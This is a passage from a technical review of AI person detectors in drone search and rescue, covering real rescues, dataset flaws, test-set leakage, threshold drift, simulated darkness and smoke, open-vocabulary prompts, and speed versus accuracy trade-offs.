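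It is hard to say how much the software contributed to this success. The drone's planned route took a camera over terrain that people on foot could not see into, and a person examining the same photographs might have noticed the body. But the software let the team check for anomalies on the hillside while a second drone was still available for a closer look.

Software also helped find the body of Nicola Ivaldo, a 64-year-old surgeon who disappeared in September 2024 on Monviso, a 3,841-metre mountain in north-west Italy. Helicopters, drones and dog teams looked for him until snow ended the search in October. On July 29, 2025, Italy's mountain rescue corps flew drones over 183 hectares of the north face and took 2,600 images in five hours, according to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*. The software went through the images in an afternoon and picked out a cluster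 of red pixels, which turned out to be the helmet on Ivaldo's body. The team confirmed the find at 3,150 metres by July 31.

ExplorersWeb writes that the rescuers had spent a year and a half improving the software's ability to recognise colours and shapes. This could describe a learned detector or a set of rules, so the case is weak evidence for either. The software also marked things other than the helmet. NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet* mentions a series of "suspicious spots" but doesn't give a number, so nobody can work out the software's precision.

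### A rescue in 2026

In June 2026, two hikers did not return from a walk at Dead Horse Gap in Australia's Snowy Mountains. Fire and Rescue NSW (2026), the New South Wales fire service, says it launched a drone as darkness fell and found them quickly. The drone's AI software identified the pair in the bush, and the operator zoomed in with the thermal camera to confirm. The drone's spotlight then guided a ground crew to them.

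But the hikers were also signalling to the drone with a red light on a phone at the time. An operator watching the screen might have seen the light, or two warm figures on a cold night, without any detector. The agency doesn't say whether the light or the detection came first, how many other things the software marked, or what kind of software it was. The drone helped rescue the hikers, but its detector may have saved only a few seconds.

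### Trials in which researchers know where people are

Field trials avoid some of these problems because the researchers know how many people are present and can count the misses. The best results for people under trees come from a group at Johannes Kepler University in Linz, Austria, which uses a method called airborne optical sectioning. A drone takes many thermal images along a path, and software aligns them at ground level and combines them. Branches are closer to the camera than the ground, so they shift between the aligned images and blur away, while a person lying still stays in the same place and becomes clearer.

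Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber (2021), in *An autonomous drone for search and rescue in forests*, tested a drone that did this and ran a learned detector on board. In 17 field experiments over several types of forest, it found 38 of 42 hidden people. On preset flight paths, it found 30 of 34, with an average precision of 86%. In the remaining experiments, it found all eight people by changing course to recheck possible finds. Venkat and Anjali, who reviewed the work, add that the drone raised only one false alert on the preset paths.

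The thermal method is slow. The drone flew at a height of about 35 metres and a speed of one metre per second, and eight flights covered about six hectares, or three quarters of a hectare each. O'Neill's colour method covers 25 hectares in 15 to 20 minutes. The thermal method also needs an accurate camera position for every image and a person who keeps still and is warmer than the ground. It therefore suits a small patch of forest where the person is likely to be better than a first pass over a whole valley.

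Ordinary colour images of forest have given much worse results. In *An aerial color image anomaly dataset for search missions in complex forested terrain*, Nathan, Gessner and colleagues (2026) released images taken from an aircraft at about 300 metres during a police search. Each pixel covered 4 cm of ground. According to Venkat and Anjali, anomaly detectors run on these images reached a precision below 3.5%, or at least 27 false detections for every correct one. YOLOv12, a learned detector, failed altogether. The labelled objects are things that look out of place, so even a correct detection may not be a person. An adult lying in the open would be more than 40 pixels long at this resolution, so pixel size alone doesn't explain the failure.

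Venkat and Anjali also filmed people in the open and near trees, at a site and with a camera that were new to their detectors. They counted a person as found if the person was among a detector's 16 highest-scoring marks in a frame. With tiling at full resolution, YOLO11n found somebody in red walking on pale gravel in 92% of frames filmed from 117 metres. Another person kept still in ordinary earth-coloured clothes while lying in the open (filmed from 117 metres), sitting by a tree (90 metres) and lying half under the canopy (60 metres). No setting found this person in more than 7.5% of frames. When the person put on a bright vest, the best results rose to 100% at 90 metres and 95% at 60 metres, but stayed low at 117 metres.

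These were short clips of one or two people, and height, pose and cover changed together, so they cannot show how much each factor matters. The results fit the Monviso case, where the software found a red helmet, a much easier target than an injured hiker in a brown jacket.

A trial can also test planners' forecasts. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) measured a YOLO detector's recall in a first experiment and used it to predict how quickly later drone searches would find people. On the first flight of the first search, detections rose at about the predicted rate. The third search produced only seven labelled sightings, too few to analyse. A rescue team could run a similar exercise on its own terrain to estimate the probability of detection there, instead of relying on a figure from a public test set.

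### When the clue is a vehicle

None of these searches depended on finding a vehicle, but many others do. A missing driver may be in a car that has left the road. A hiker's parked car shows where the walk began, and in a flash flood people may be trapped inside a car or standing on its roof.

Cars are easier to see than people. A typical car is about 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide. In a thermal image taken from 100 m, the height at which the Norwegian police fly, it measures about 50 by 20 pixels, while an adult lying down is about 20 pixels long. A car also keeps its shape, while a person may be curled up or half covered. A car's engine stays warm for a while after a drive, but a car left outside overnight may be no warmer than the road.

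Floods remove much of this advantage. When water reaches the windows, only the roof shows, and a detector trained on cars on dry roads may not recognise it. Once muddy water covers the roof, the car doesn't show up in colour or thermal images, and searchers need sonar or divers. Public test images are little help in measuring how much worse detectors perform in floods, because most show ordinary traffic and parked cars. FloodNet, a set of drone images taken after Hurricane Harvey flooded parts of Texas in 2017, separates flooded buildings and roads from dry ones but puts all vehicles in one class. A score for that class cannot show how well a detector finds flooded cars.

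In a town, most cars have nothing to do with the search, so a detector could mark 500 cars correctly without helping the coordinator. The detector becomes useful when searchers know the car's colour and model, or when a car is somewhere it should not be, such as in a ravine or a river.

Finding a missing hiker's car can change a search more than many flights over empty ground. If the hiker was equally likely to have set out from any of four trailheads, finding the car at one raises the probability that the hiker is in the surrounding area from 25% to nearly 100%, and teams can leave the other three. Finding Wu-Murad's backpack similarly moved the search to a different trail.

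A detector trained only to find people will not mark such clues. Venkat and Anjali trained their small detector to ignore vehicles. Manzini and Murphy criticise the standard rescue image sets for leaving out backpacks and clothing, or for deliberately including them as things a detector should not mark. A coordinator who wants to find a car or a rucksack needs a detector trained to find it, or a person to look through the images.

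### Why success stories do not give a success rate

Murphy and Manzini counted three real uses up to 2023, one of them successful. This is not a reliable success rate, because they could count only searches that someone had written about, and a rescue is far more likely to be written up than a search that produced only false alarms.

Published cases can overstate how often detectors succeed if successes are reported more often than failures. Suppose a detector finds the missing person in 10 of 100 searches, and the press or journals report eight of the successes and two of the failures. Readers would see a success rate of 80%, when the true rate is 10%. The drone maker DJI keeps a public map of rescues, which by 2023 listed 600 incidents in which drones had reportedly saved 1,002 lives. The map doesn't show how many drone searches failed.

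Even a complete list would mix searches in which the drones never photographed the missing person with searches in which the detector missed someone who was in the images. If the drones photographed the missing person in only 40 of the 100 searches, the detector's ten finds amount to 10% of all the searches but 25% of those in which it could have succeeded. The 10% figure helps an agency decide whether drone searches are worth the money, while the 25% figure is a better measure of the detector.

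Even when a search succeeds, it is hard to tell how much the detector contributed. The Australian hikers were waving a light, and a company's staff wrote most of the Polish account. The successful searches may also be the easy ones, with people in the open or in bright clothing, so their results may not apply to someone under a tree. Many benchmark scores fail to carry over for related reasons.

Rescuers could recover some of the missing evidence by rechecking their old images whenever a missing person is later found. If an image shows the place where the person was and was taken while they were there, someone can check whether the person is visible and whether the detector marked them. Manzini and Murphy have made the Wu-Murad images public, so this may still be possible for her case, although only some of the images include a location.

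## Why do test scores fail to carry over to the field?

The detector that marked 84% of the people in HERIDAL's test images routinely missed members of the search team in the Wu-Murad pictures. Those pictures differed from the test images in terrain, camera angle, height and resolution, so nobody can say how much each difference mattered. Other researchers have measured several such differences separately, and the effects vary widely. On one set of images, heavy simulated rain lowered a detector's recall by about four points, while simulated dusk reduced it to zero.

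### What the standard images show

Most detectors that look for missing people in drone images are trained on one of three datasets. HERIDAL contains photographs of wilderness taken from high up. SARD contains frames from drone videos of actors playing injured or lost people, filmed from lower down. WiSARD pairs colour images with thermal ones. By 2023, researchers had trained at least 19 detectors on these datasets, according to Manzini and Murphy.

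They argue that all three datasets often show unrealistic scenes. The people tend to wear bright, clean clothes, while rescuers often find missing people covered in mud. Many stand in the open or on a trail, though lost people typically seek shelter and move to lower ground. Some hold a drone controller. A network learns any feature that helps it match the labelled boxes, so it may rely on a bright jacket or an upright posture that the missing person doesn't have. The weather in HERIDAL and SARD is also always calm and clear.

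*WiSARD* (2023), by Broyles, Hayner and Leung, describes a more varied set of drone flights, made in several wilderness environments and under different operating conditions. That variety should make a detector less sensitive to terrain and weather, but it doesn't correct the problems with clothing and poses.

People can appear much larger in public thermal image sets than in the images rescuers take. *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions* (Büttner, Führer and colleagues, 2026) compared public sets with 1,988 thermal images that rescue organisations and police had taken on operations and joint exercises. In the rescuers' images, the average box around a person was 2% of the picture's height, or about 10 pixels. In WiSARD, one of the public sets, it was 6.8%, or about 35 pixels. Ten pixels is roughly the minimum that Burke and colleagues gave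 for telling a human from another warm object.

Büttner and colleagues found that detectors trained on the existing datasets did not perform reliably on the rescuers' images. They made a new training set of images taken from cable cars, towers and bridges, with volunteers posing as casualties on alpine slopes, and detectors trained on it did better. The new set also covers summer days, when rocks can be at least as warm as a person. But the people in it still fill a larger share of the picture than those in the rescuers' images, 3.5% of the height on average.

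Adding more images does not help much if they come from the wrong places. In *Human Detection in UAV Thermal Imagery*, Ulmămei, D'Adamo and colleagues (2025) combined ten sources into a collection of more than 75,000 thermal images, many of towns or open fields. They report that detectors trained on such a mixture did poorly, and even worse on small targets. They added their own pictures of people in the mountains, but took them all on clear days.

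### How rescue teams take their pictures

Part of the mismatch comes from how drone teams collect images during a search. Murphy and Manzini argue that a learned detector often cannot use these images well. In the Wu-Murad search, most of the images came from video. They included both overhead and slanted views, taken at different heights and times of day. Where the canopy was dense, the pilots flew below the treetops, and the HERIDAL dataset has no views like that.

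Flying height determines how large a person appears in the image. The boxes around people in HERIDAL average 64 pixels on a side, about the length of an adult lying down when each pixel covers just under 3 cm of ground. If the team flies the same camera twice as high, that person spans only 32 pixels, and the detector's training images contain few people that small.

Venkat and Anjali measured this effect with their clips of the walker in red. YOLO11n, trained on HERIDAL and run on full-resolution tiles, found the walker in 92% of frames from 117 metres but only 4% from 9 metres. A version trained only on everyday photographs found the walker in 88% of frames from 9 metres but at most 16% from 117 metres. Tiling probably explains part of the HERIDAL version's drop at 9 metres, because it keeps every pixel and so makes a nearby person very large in the network's input. When they shrank the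 whole frame instead, the HERIDAL version reached 69% from 9 metres, but no single setting worked well at every height.

Murphy and Manzini recommend that teams take GPS-tagged still photographs, not video or thermal images, and fly an automatic pattern in which neighbouring pictures overlap by 60%. The camera should point straight down. Flights near midday give the fewest shadows, and the drone should fly at a height where people appear the same size as in the detector's training images. On a hillside, the team can divide the slope into roughly level steps and fly each one at the same height above the ground.

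Some of this advice suits the detector better than the search. Thermal cameras are most useful on the first night, when the person is most likely to be alive, and a team cannot wait until noon to begin. Murphy and Manzini accept that midday flying is usually impractical. The Lake District group that found Charles Kelly tilted its camera to face the slope. Its colour software can work from any angle, but a detector trained on views from straight above may not. The alternative is to train detectors on the kinds of pictures rescuers take, which would mean collecting and labelling images from real searches.

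### Test images that the detector has already seen

A test measures how well a detector handles new scenes only if those scenes were not in its training data. This is easy to get wrong with drone video, because two frames taken a second apart show the same person beside the same rock. If one frame is used for training and the other for testing, the network can score well by having memorized the scene.

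Venkat and Anjali checked a modified copy of HERIDAL available online. They found that 66 of its 103 test images were byte-for-byte identical to training images. The test images also came from the same places as training images, but were labelled with different location codes.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a detector has memorised the 66 duplicates and finds everyone in them, but finds only 60% of the people in the other 37 images. If each image shows the same number of people, its recall on the whole test is 86%. In Venkat and Anjali's experiments, removing the duplicates changed the results by less than one point, because they had already kept whole locations out of training. They make no claim about other copies of HERIDAL, so the duplicates they found do not show that every published HERIDAL score is too high.

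HIT-UAV, a public set of 2,898 thermal drone images, appears to consist of 39 blocks of consecutive recording, and every block has frames in both the published training and test sets. Venkat and Anjali tested a very small detector of their own design, with 46,000 parameters, and set its threshold to give 0.1 false alarms per frame. It found 32.7% of the labelled people on the published split, but 12.3% when they kept whole blocks out of training.

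The detector found fewer people in the held-out blocks even though it raised more false alarms there, 0.18 per frame compared with 0.11 in the other test. Venkat and Anjali call this comparison exploratory, partly because they had chosen one of the detector's settings using frames from some of the held-out blocks. The two tests also differed in other ways, so shared recordings may not account for the whole gap. The gap might be larger or smaller for a bigger detector.

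Altered copies cause a further problem, because two papers that name the same image set may have used different images. SARD's makers documented 1,981 frames, but the copy used in *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani) has 5,755, apparently because somebody uploaded different frames over time. *AegisBench* kept images with matching filename codes together so that near-identical frames would not fall on both sides of the split.

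### How the score is counted

A detector's score on the same images can change with the scoring rules. Manzini and Murphy scored their EfficientDet detector on HERIDAL under two sets of rules, with the threshold at 0.5 for both. Its recall was 84.0% under the rules of a general object detection contest and 91.4% under a scheme designed for search and rescue.

Test scores depend heavily on how closely a detector's box must fit the labelled one. Fit is usually measured as overlap, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In *AegisBench*, a YOLOv11 detector had an average precision of 80% on HERIDAL when an overlap of 50% was enough to count as a hit. The figure fell to 51% when averaged over stricter thresholds, up to an overlap of 95%. A rescuer would hardly care about the difference, since a box that is a few pixels off still leads to the person.

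Manzini and Murphy also found that papers rarely state the threshold behind their precision and recall. In their comparison, the detector with the highest average precision under the rescue scheme had settings that its developers had adjusted on the test images. This is a milder version of the problem with shared images, because the settings may suit the test images better than new ones.

HERIDAL's official test set is also small, with 337 people in 101 images. In AegisBench, Faster R-CNN, another standard detector, had a recall of 74.5% on these images, with a 95% interval from 66% to 83%. The other two detectors scored 76.9% and 79.2%, both well inside that interval. A team choosing among the three on these scores would be relying on differences that could be chance.

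### Thresholds set somewhere else

Even with new images and clear scoring rules, a fixed detection threshold can perform differently in a new place. A threshold that gives few false alarms over a meadow may give many over a scree slope, where thousands of pale rocks are about the size of a person.

Venkat and Anjali tested this on 15 HERIDAL locations. They trained YOLO11n on some locations, chose the threshold at another, and applied that threshold unchanged to held-out locations. They ran the experiment twice with the same recipe. The table gives false alarms per image and the share of people found.

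| Target, false alarms per image | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.70, with 52.6% recall | 0.87, with 45.1% recall |
| 1.0 | 3.08, with 59.0% recall | 1.68, with 53.1% recall |

The detector raised 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as planned. In a search with 1,000 pictures, a coordinator who expected 500 false alarms would get between 870 and 1,700. At five seconds each, about the pace of the analysts in Cergowa, checking them would take between 73 and 142 minutes instead of 42.

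A threshold low enough to let in the extra false alarms also catches more people, which makes recall look better. Venkat and Anjali worked out afterwards which threshold would have given 0.5 false alarms per image at the new locations. At that threshold, YOLO11n found only 36.9% of the people.

They tried to correct the problem with a second network, meant to run on a ground computer, that rescored the 16 strongest marks in each image. At the lower target, recall rose from 44.9% to 53.7%. False alarms fell from 0.86 to 0.64 per image overall, but fell at only six of the 15 locations, and the change could have been due to chance. The second network therefore helped find people but did not make the false alarm rate predictable.

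Another option is to set the threshold at the search site, using pictures of ground the team knows is empty. Venkat and Anjali plan to test this. It could keep false alarms close to the target number, but pictures without people cannot show how many people the detector will miss.

### Darkness, smoke and glare

Searches often take place at night or after floods, fires and storms, conditions that HERIDAL and SARD do not show. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani of Flower Mound High School in Texas simulated nine such conditions at three levels of severity by altering the test images from both datasets. They tested three detectors with different designs, Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR. They chose each detector's threshold on unaltered images and kept it fixed for the altered ones.

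On the unaltered test images, the three detectors found 75% to 79% of the people in HERIDAL and 88% to 89% of those in SARD. The table shows YOLOv11's recall under the most severe version of each condition.

| Simulated condition | HERIDAL | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9% | 89.1% |
| Sun glare on water | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| Standing water | 39.8% | 49.5% |
| Muddy water | 16.3% | 19.1% |
| Smoke | 40.7% | 39.1% |
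| Haze lit by fire | 14.5% | 9.9% |
| Dust | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| Rain | 5.6% | 85.5% |
| Motion blur | 0.3% | 47.8% |
| Dusk | 0% | 0% |

Even the score in the first row may be higher than the detector would achieve at a new site. YOLOv11 marked 76.9% of the people in HERIDAL, with about 0.4 false alarms per image. Venkat and Anjali's detector found less than half that share at held-out locations, with 0.5 false alarms per image. It also used a smaller network and shrunken images, so the new locations explain only part of the gap.

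The dusk images represent a loss of about 4.5 stops, which leaves about 1/22 of the light. None of the three detectors found anyone in either set, and their average precision was 1% or less, so a different threshold would not have helped. At the mildest level of darkening, which keeps a third of the light, Faster R-CNN still found 45% of the people in HERIDAL, while YOLOv11 found 5% and RT-DETR found none. The people were therefore still visible in those images, and the choice of detector mattered a great deal.

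Glare caused wrong marks as well as misses. On SARD, it cut Faster R-CNN's recall from 88% to 63% and its precision from 96.7% to 51.3%. Wrong marks rose from 33 to 655 over 862 images, or from 0.04 to 0.76 per image. A team would notice this many wrong marks, but it would have no such warning when the detector misses a person in the dark.

The results for rain and blur show how hard it is to apply such figures to another camera. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled the length of the blur to the picture's width, so the worst blur was 100 pixels long on HERIDAL's large photographs and 16 on SARD's small frames. Most people in both sets measure between 32 and 96 pixels, so the blur smeared a person in HERIDAL beyond recognition but only softened one in SARD. Vinaykumar and Kamasani warn against attributing the difference between the two sets to flying height.

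A team also cannot estimate the loss in detection from how hazy a picture looks. The heaviest smoke and the heaviest dust reduced image contrast by almost the same amount, but YOLOv11 found 39% of the people in SARD through the smoke and 6% through the dust. Nobody has yet tested whether the dust's colour, patchiness or grain causes the difference.

Retraining helped a little. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained each detector with extra SARD images darkened to the two milder levels, then tested it on the darkest level. Recall rose from zero to 19% for YOLOv11, 12% for Faster R-CNN and 6% for RT-DETR. Across the other simulated conditions, average recall rose by 3.7 points for Faster R-CNN but fell by 1.9 points for YOLOv11 and 4.3 for RT-DETR.

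Vinaykumar and Kamasani also ran YOLOv11 on 300 real drone pictures taken at dusk or at night. It found 2 of the 759 people in them before retraining and 4 after. This agrees with the simulation, but the pictures show city streets under artificial light and the detector had been trained on staged rescue scenes, so it might have missed many of the same people by day. They had no daytime pictures of the same streets to compare, and they list this comparison as the first check to add.

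The simulated effects have other limits. They apply one condition at a time, while a flood at night combines several, and their severity levels do not come from measurements at real incidents. The dusk images are also darker than some real ones would be, because a drone's camera normally responds to low light by lengthening the exposure or amplifying the signal, which brightens the picture but adds blur or noise. Brightening the images before detection might recover many of the missed objects if darkness itself causes the misses, but not if noise does. Vinaykumar and Kamasani have not yet separated the effects of darkness and noise.

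### Detectors that search for a word

An open-vocabulary detector looks for whatever the user types. It has learned from images paired with text, so a rescuer can search for "person", "red backpack" or "shoes" without training a new network. This could make it possible to detect a missing person's belongings, which some detectors ignore. But the results depend on the wording of the request as well as on the images.

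In *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four of these detectors on 14,980 forest images that simulate the view from a drone flying below the treetops. Some images show people, and others show clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags that the researchers placed on the ground. The table compares the detectors' average precision for people with the number of times they marked a person in 4,400 images that contained none. The threshold for these false marks was 0.25. "Six words" means that the request named the five kinds of belongings as well as "person".

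| Detector | Average precision, six words | False marks, six words | False marks after forest training, "person" only | False marks after forest training, six words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO | 57.8% | 1,467 | 5,172 | 301 |
| GLIP | 56.8% | 91,457 | 27,913 | 3,172 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 54.3% | 2,642 | 3,790 | 1,375 |
| OWLv2 | 58.0% | 0 | 216 | 216 |

The four detectors have nearly the same average precision, but before the forest training GLIP raised about 21 false alarms per image and GroundingDINO about one for every three images. Average precision depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can do well by ranking most real people above its mistakes, even if thousands of those mistakes score above 0.25. OWLv2 raised no false alarms, but its scores are low in general, and at a threshold of 0.5 it also marked none of the real people. The same threshold is therefore stricter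 for some detectors than for others.

Naming belongings as well as people reduced false alarms for most of the detectors, probably because a detector given only the label "person" may apply it to a jacket on the ground. Before the forest training, 74% of GroundingDINO's false marks were on belongings when "person" was the only label. In a real search, a mark on a lost jacket would be a valuable clue. All but 180 of the 4,400 images contained belongings, so the counts cannot be used to predict how many false alarms to expect over ordinary forest.

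Small changes in the prompt's wording could also lower accuracy. When Kim and colleagues replaced "person" with "hiker", GLIP's average precision for people fell from 57% to 22%. Even after the forest training, replacing "person" with "missing person" cut GroundingDINO's average precision from 64% to 39%. At a threshold of 0.5, adding words to the prompt made OmDet-Turbo miss up to 36% of the people it had marked when asked for "person" alone, though the forest training reduced this to about 2%. A team that freezes the threshold would therefore also need to freeze the prompt's wording.

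These detectors may do much worse on images taken from high above, where people and objects look unlike those in ordinary photographs. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) reports a test on general aerial images with 80 kinds of object. OWLv2 did best but found only 24.7% of the objects, and 69% of its detections were wrong. GroundingDINO found 218 of 86,558 objects when the prompt named all 80 kinds at once. These figures combine every kind of object, so they do not give a separate recall for people.

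### General vision-language models

General models that accept images and text, such as Gemini and Claude, can describe a scene and look for objects in it. Researchers have begun to put them on drones, but the 2026 trials provide little evidence of how reliably they would find a missing person.

In *Towards Reliable Aerial Ground Vehicle Collaboration* (2026), a drone photographed a staged disaster with smoke, hazard cones and mannequins. An OpenAI model judged whether each picture contained a hazard, and it identified all three kinds. This was a demonstration, with no count of misses or false alarms. The model also gave only a yes or no for each picture, so a person would still have to find the target in it.

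*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) describes trials in which multimodal LLMs steered a small drone towards objects such as a toy plane. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in four of five real search flights and Claude Opus 5 in two of five. Across four kinds of task, Gemini's success rate fell from 64% in simulation to 45% in real flights, and Claude's fell from 46% to 30%. With five flights per task, these rates are rough, and a failed flight may reflect poor steering as much as poor vision.

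Such a model's recall on HERIDAL might be misleading, because the images have been public for years and the model's training data may include them.

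## How much accuracy is given up for speed?

Running a detector on a full-resolution drone image takes more computing time than running it on a shrunken copy. Drones carry small computers and keep moving, so designers often settle for the shrunken copy. Whether this is necessary depends on how fast the detector has to be.

### What "real time" has to mean

*LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026), a paper on a small detector for drones, gives 20 frames per second as the usual minimum for flight below 30 km/h. A search can work with far fewer because each patch of ground stays in view for several seconds.

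The time in view, T, depends on the flying height h, the speed v and the camera's angle of view in the direction of flight, β. If the camera points straight down at flat ground,

T = 2h tan(β/2) / v

The top line of the table gives the length of ground in the picture. Ghitri's *A Lightweight UAV-Based SAR System for Human Detection and Monocular Geolocation* gives the field of view of the DJI Air 3S, a consumer drone, as 76° across the picture and 49° from top to bottom. At a height of 100 m, its picture covers 156 m by 91 m of ground. A drone flying at 10 metres per second keeps a point on the ground in view for 9.1 seconds. The table also shows how many pixels long a 1.7 m adult lying across the picture would be in a 4K frame and in the same frame shrunk to 640 pixels wide.

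| Height | Ground in view along the flight path | Time in view at 10 m/s | Adult in the 4K frame | Adult in the shrunken frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 27 m | 2.7 s | 139 pixels | 23 pixels |
| 60 m | 55 m | 5.5 s | 70 pixels | 12 pixels |
| 100 m | 91 m | 9.1 s | 42 pixels | 7 pixels |

At 100 m, a detector that processes one frame per second gets nine chances to spot the person. At 20 frames per second it gets about 180, but most of those frames are nearly identical, so the extra ones add little. The 60% overlap that Murphy and Manzini recommend requires only one picture every 3.6 seconds. *Real-Time Search and Rescue with Drones* (Ciccone and Ceruti, 2025) sets a target of one to two frames per second and describes this as enough for a drone that hovers or scans slowly.

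A detector needs to process more frames per second when the aircraft flies low or trees block the view. If a gap in the branches exposes someone for only 0.3 seconds, a detector running once per second has a 30% chance of processing a frame in that time, while one running five times per second always processes at least one.

Flying faster also blurs the image. In the example at 100 m, each pixel of the 4K frame covers 4 cm, so an exposure of a tenth of a second at 10 metres per second smears a person over about 25 pixels. Ning and Vandewalle (2026), in *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search*, simulated exposures of that length using drone videos of people in the water and on boats. They retrained two detectors on the blurred images and tested them on recordings not used in training, with a threshold of 0.25. Recall per labelled person fell from 32% to 22% for YOLOv8n and from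 38% to 30% for RT-DETR. In poor light, when exposures are longer, flying faster can therefore reduce accuracy even if the computer keeps up.

### Live warnings, review after landing and overnight processing

For a live warning, the detector has to keep up with the camera and report quickly. If the warning arrives while the person is still in view, the pilot can stop and zoom in. *Beyond Visual Line of Sight* (2025) reports an average of 2.6 seconds for a system that detects people on the drone and sends the picture to a large model in the cloud for a description, though the times it lists for the separate steps add up to 3.6 seconds. At 10 metres per second, the drone would fly 26 to 36 m in that time, so someone who had just entered the picture at 100 m would still be in it.

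After the flight, a faster computer can process the images. A 25-minute flight with a photograph every 3.6 seconds produces about 410 images. Covering a 4K frame at full resolution takes 24 tiles, and Venkat and Anjali timed one pass of YOLO11n at about 15 milliseconds on a desktop processor. At that rate, the detector would process all the images in about two and a half minutes, plus the time to copy and open the files.

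Overnight processing suits very large collections or much heavier networks. At the same rate, the 18,759 images from the Wu-Murad search would take just under two hours if each were split into 24 tiles. A network needing ten times as much computing would take 19 hours on one such computer. A faster detector would have made almost no difference in the Cergowa rescue, where the delay came from leaving the marks unchecked.

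### Smaller networks or smaller pictures

Designers can save time by using a smaller network or smaller images. *Data-driven optimization of YOLOv8n for drone search missions* (Orkushpayev, Sapakova and colleagues) compared three sizes of YOLOv8 on a low-resolution copy of HERIDAL, after training them on other image sets. The smallest found 54.4% of the people and took 5.2 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor. The medium version found 61.2% in 26.6 milliseconds, while the largest took 76.6 milliseconds and found slightly fewer, 60.8%. Precision was between 81% and 84% for all three, but the comparison gives no threshold. The medium network's extra seven percentage points could be worth the added time when images are processed after the drone lands.

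A better design can also improve accuracy with almost no loss of speed. Ciccone and Ceruti changed how YOLOv5s combines fine and coarse detail, which raised its recall on HERIDAL from 67% to 74% with only 4% more arithmetic. They do not say whether they kept whole locations out of training, so the gain may differ at a new site.

Shrinking the image can reduce accuracy more than shrinking the network. *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* (Becker, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors marked almost nothing smaller than about six pixels in the network's input. The adult in the shrunken frame from 100 m is seven pixels long and two wide. The paper mostly used VisDrone, a set of drone images of streets and other busy scenes. On those images, a small network with an input 2,048 pixels wide had an average precision of 38.5%, against 36.8% for a medium network at 1,280 pixels that needed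 slightly more computing. Both figures are averages over strict rules for how closely the boxes must fit. A team with a fixed amount of computing power would do better to use it for a larger input image than for a bigger network, at least for scenes like these.

A larger input image improves accuracy only if the detector was trained on people of about the same size in pixels as those it has to find. Orkushpayev and colleagues trained YOLOv8n at 640 pixels and tested it on full-resolution HERIDAL images shrunk to several sizes. When the image size rose from 768 to 1,280 pixels, recall fell from 62.8% to 52.4%, precision fell from 78% to 56%, and processing took nearly three times as long. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by training and testing each detector at the same resolution.

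The next table shows the share of frames in Venkat and Anjali's clips in which the walker in red was among YOLO11n's 16 highest-scoring marks, and the computing this took. The model was trained on HERIDAL images from other sites. One standard pass is one run of the network on a picture 640 pixels wide.

| Input | Standard passes per frame | From 117 m | From 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame shrunk to 640 pixels | 1 | 2% | 69% |
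| Whole frame shrunk to 1,280 pixels | 4 | 89% | 17% |
| 24 full-resolution tiles | 24 | 92% | 4% |

From 117 m, going from one pass to four turned a nearly useless detector into a good one for this walker, while going from four to 24 added three points. The same change made it much worse from 9 m. The clips show one person in bright clothing, so four passes may not be enough for everyone. The results also suggest that the software should choose its input size based on the drone's height, which Venkat and Anjali plan to test.

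### When tiling is worth the time

Tiling can also create errors, because a person on the edge between two tiles may appear as two fragments. The tiles therefore usually overlap, and the software merges the boxes afterwards. On VisDrone, Becker and colleagues added tiles to a whole-frame pass at 2,048 pixels. This raised the time per image from 10 to 51 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, but average precision on new images stayed at about 33%. Their own merging method raised average precision to about 35% and took 77 milliseconds per image.

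Tiles helped more on DOTA, a set of aerial images several thousand pixels wide. The graphics card had too little memory to train a network on whole images of that size. Tiles with the new merging method raised one small detector's average precision from 65.5% to 71.0%, with a 50% overlap counted as a hit, but processing took almost five times as long. Becker and colleagues recommend their tiling method for analysis after the flight and a single high-resolution pass when delay matters more.

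Cutting each picture into fewer tiles also saves time when the drone flies low and people already appear large. In *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning*, Ahmed and Pizarro (2025) calculated how far they could shrink each picture while a person in the water still covered about 80 pixels. At 100 m, with a lens that covers 65°, the picture has to be about 1,650 pixels wide, less than half the width of a 4K frame. They compared this method with other settings on SeaDronesSee, a set of drone images of swimmers, boats and other objects at sea.

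| Method | Frames per second | mAP at 50% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Whole frame shrunk to 640 pixels | 7.0 | 35% |
| Fewer tiles at low height, faster version | 2.6 | 48% |
| Fewer tiles at low height, finer version | 1.9 | 52% |
| Full-resolution tiles at every height | 0.6 | 62% |

Ahmed and Pizarro call 0.6 frames per second impractical, but in the example at 100 m, each point would still appear in five processed frames. Full tiling would then be the better choice if the drone's own computer could match that speed. They do not name the hardware behind these figures. At 30 m, each point would appear in only one or two processed frames. They report that their method beat full tiling on small objects, but shrinking the pictures moved many larger objects into the "small" group, so the scores cover different sets of objects. Frames from one flight may also appear in both their training and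 test sets, which could raise all four scores.

When a drone flies higher, the longer time in view makes up for only part of the slower processing. At twice the height, a point stays in view twice as long, but keeping people the same size in the network's input takes about four times as many tiles. The detector therefore processes each person about half as many times.

### Skipping frames and parts of frames

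Skipping frames loses little accuracy when neighbouring frames show the same thing. *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) ran a detector on every third frame of video from a drone over a car park. Detection still took 91% of the computing time, so running it on every frame would have nearly tripled the total.

Their software also selected which detected objects to examine further, and this caused misses. It selected only objects in places where it had rarely recorded anything. On one flight, a pickup truck in a staged event stood across a driveway the whole time, so the software treated a vehicle there as normal and never examined it further. The same rule could cause a search to miss a person lying still in view of a hovering drone. After a correction to its speed measurements, the system reported one of seven staged events over four flights.

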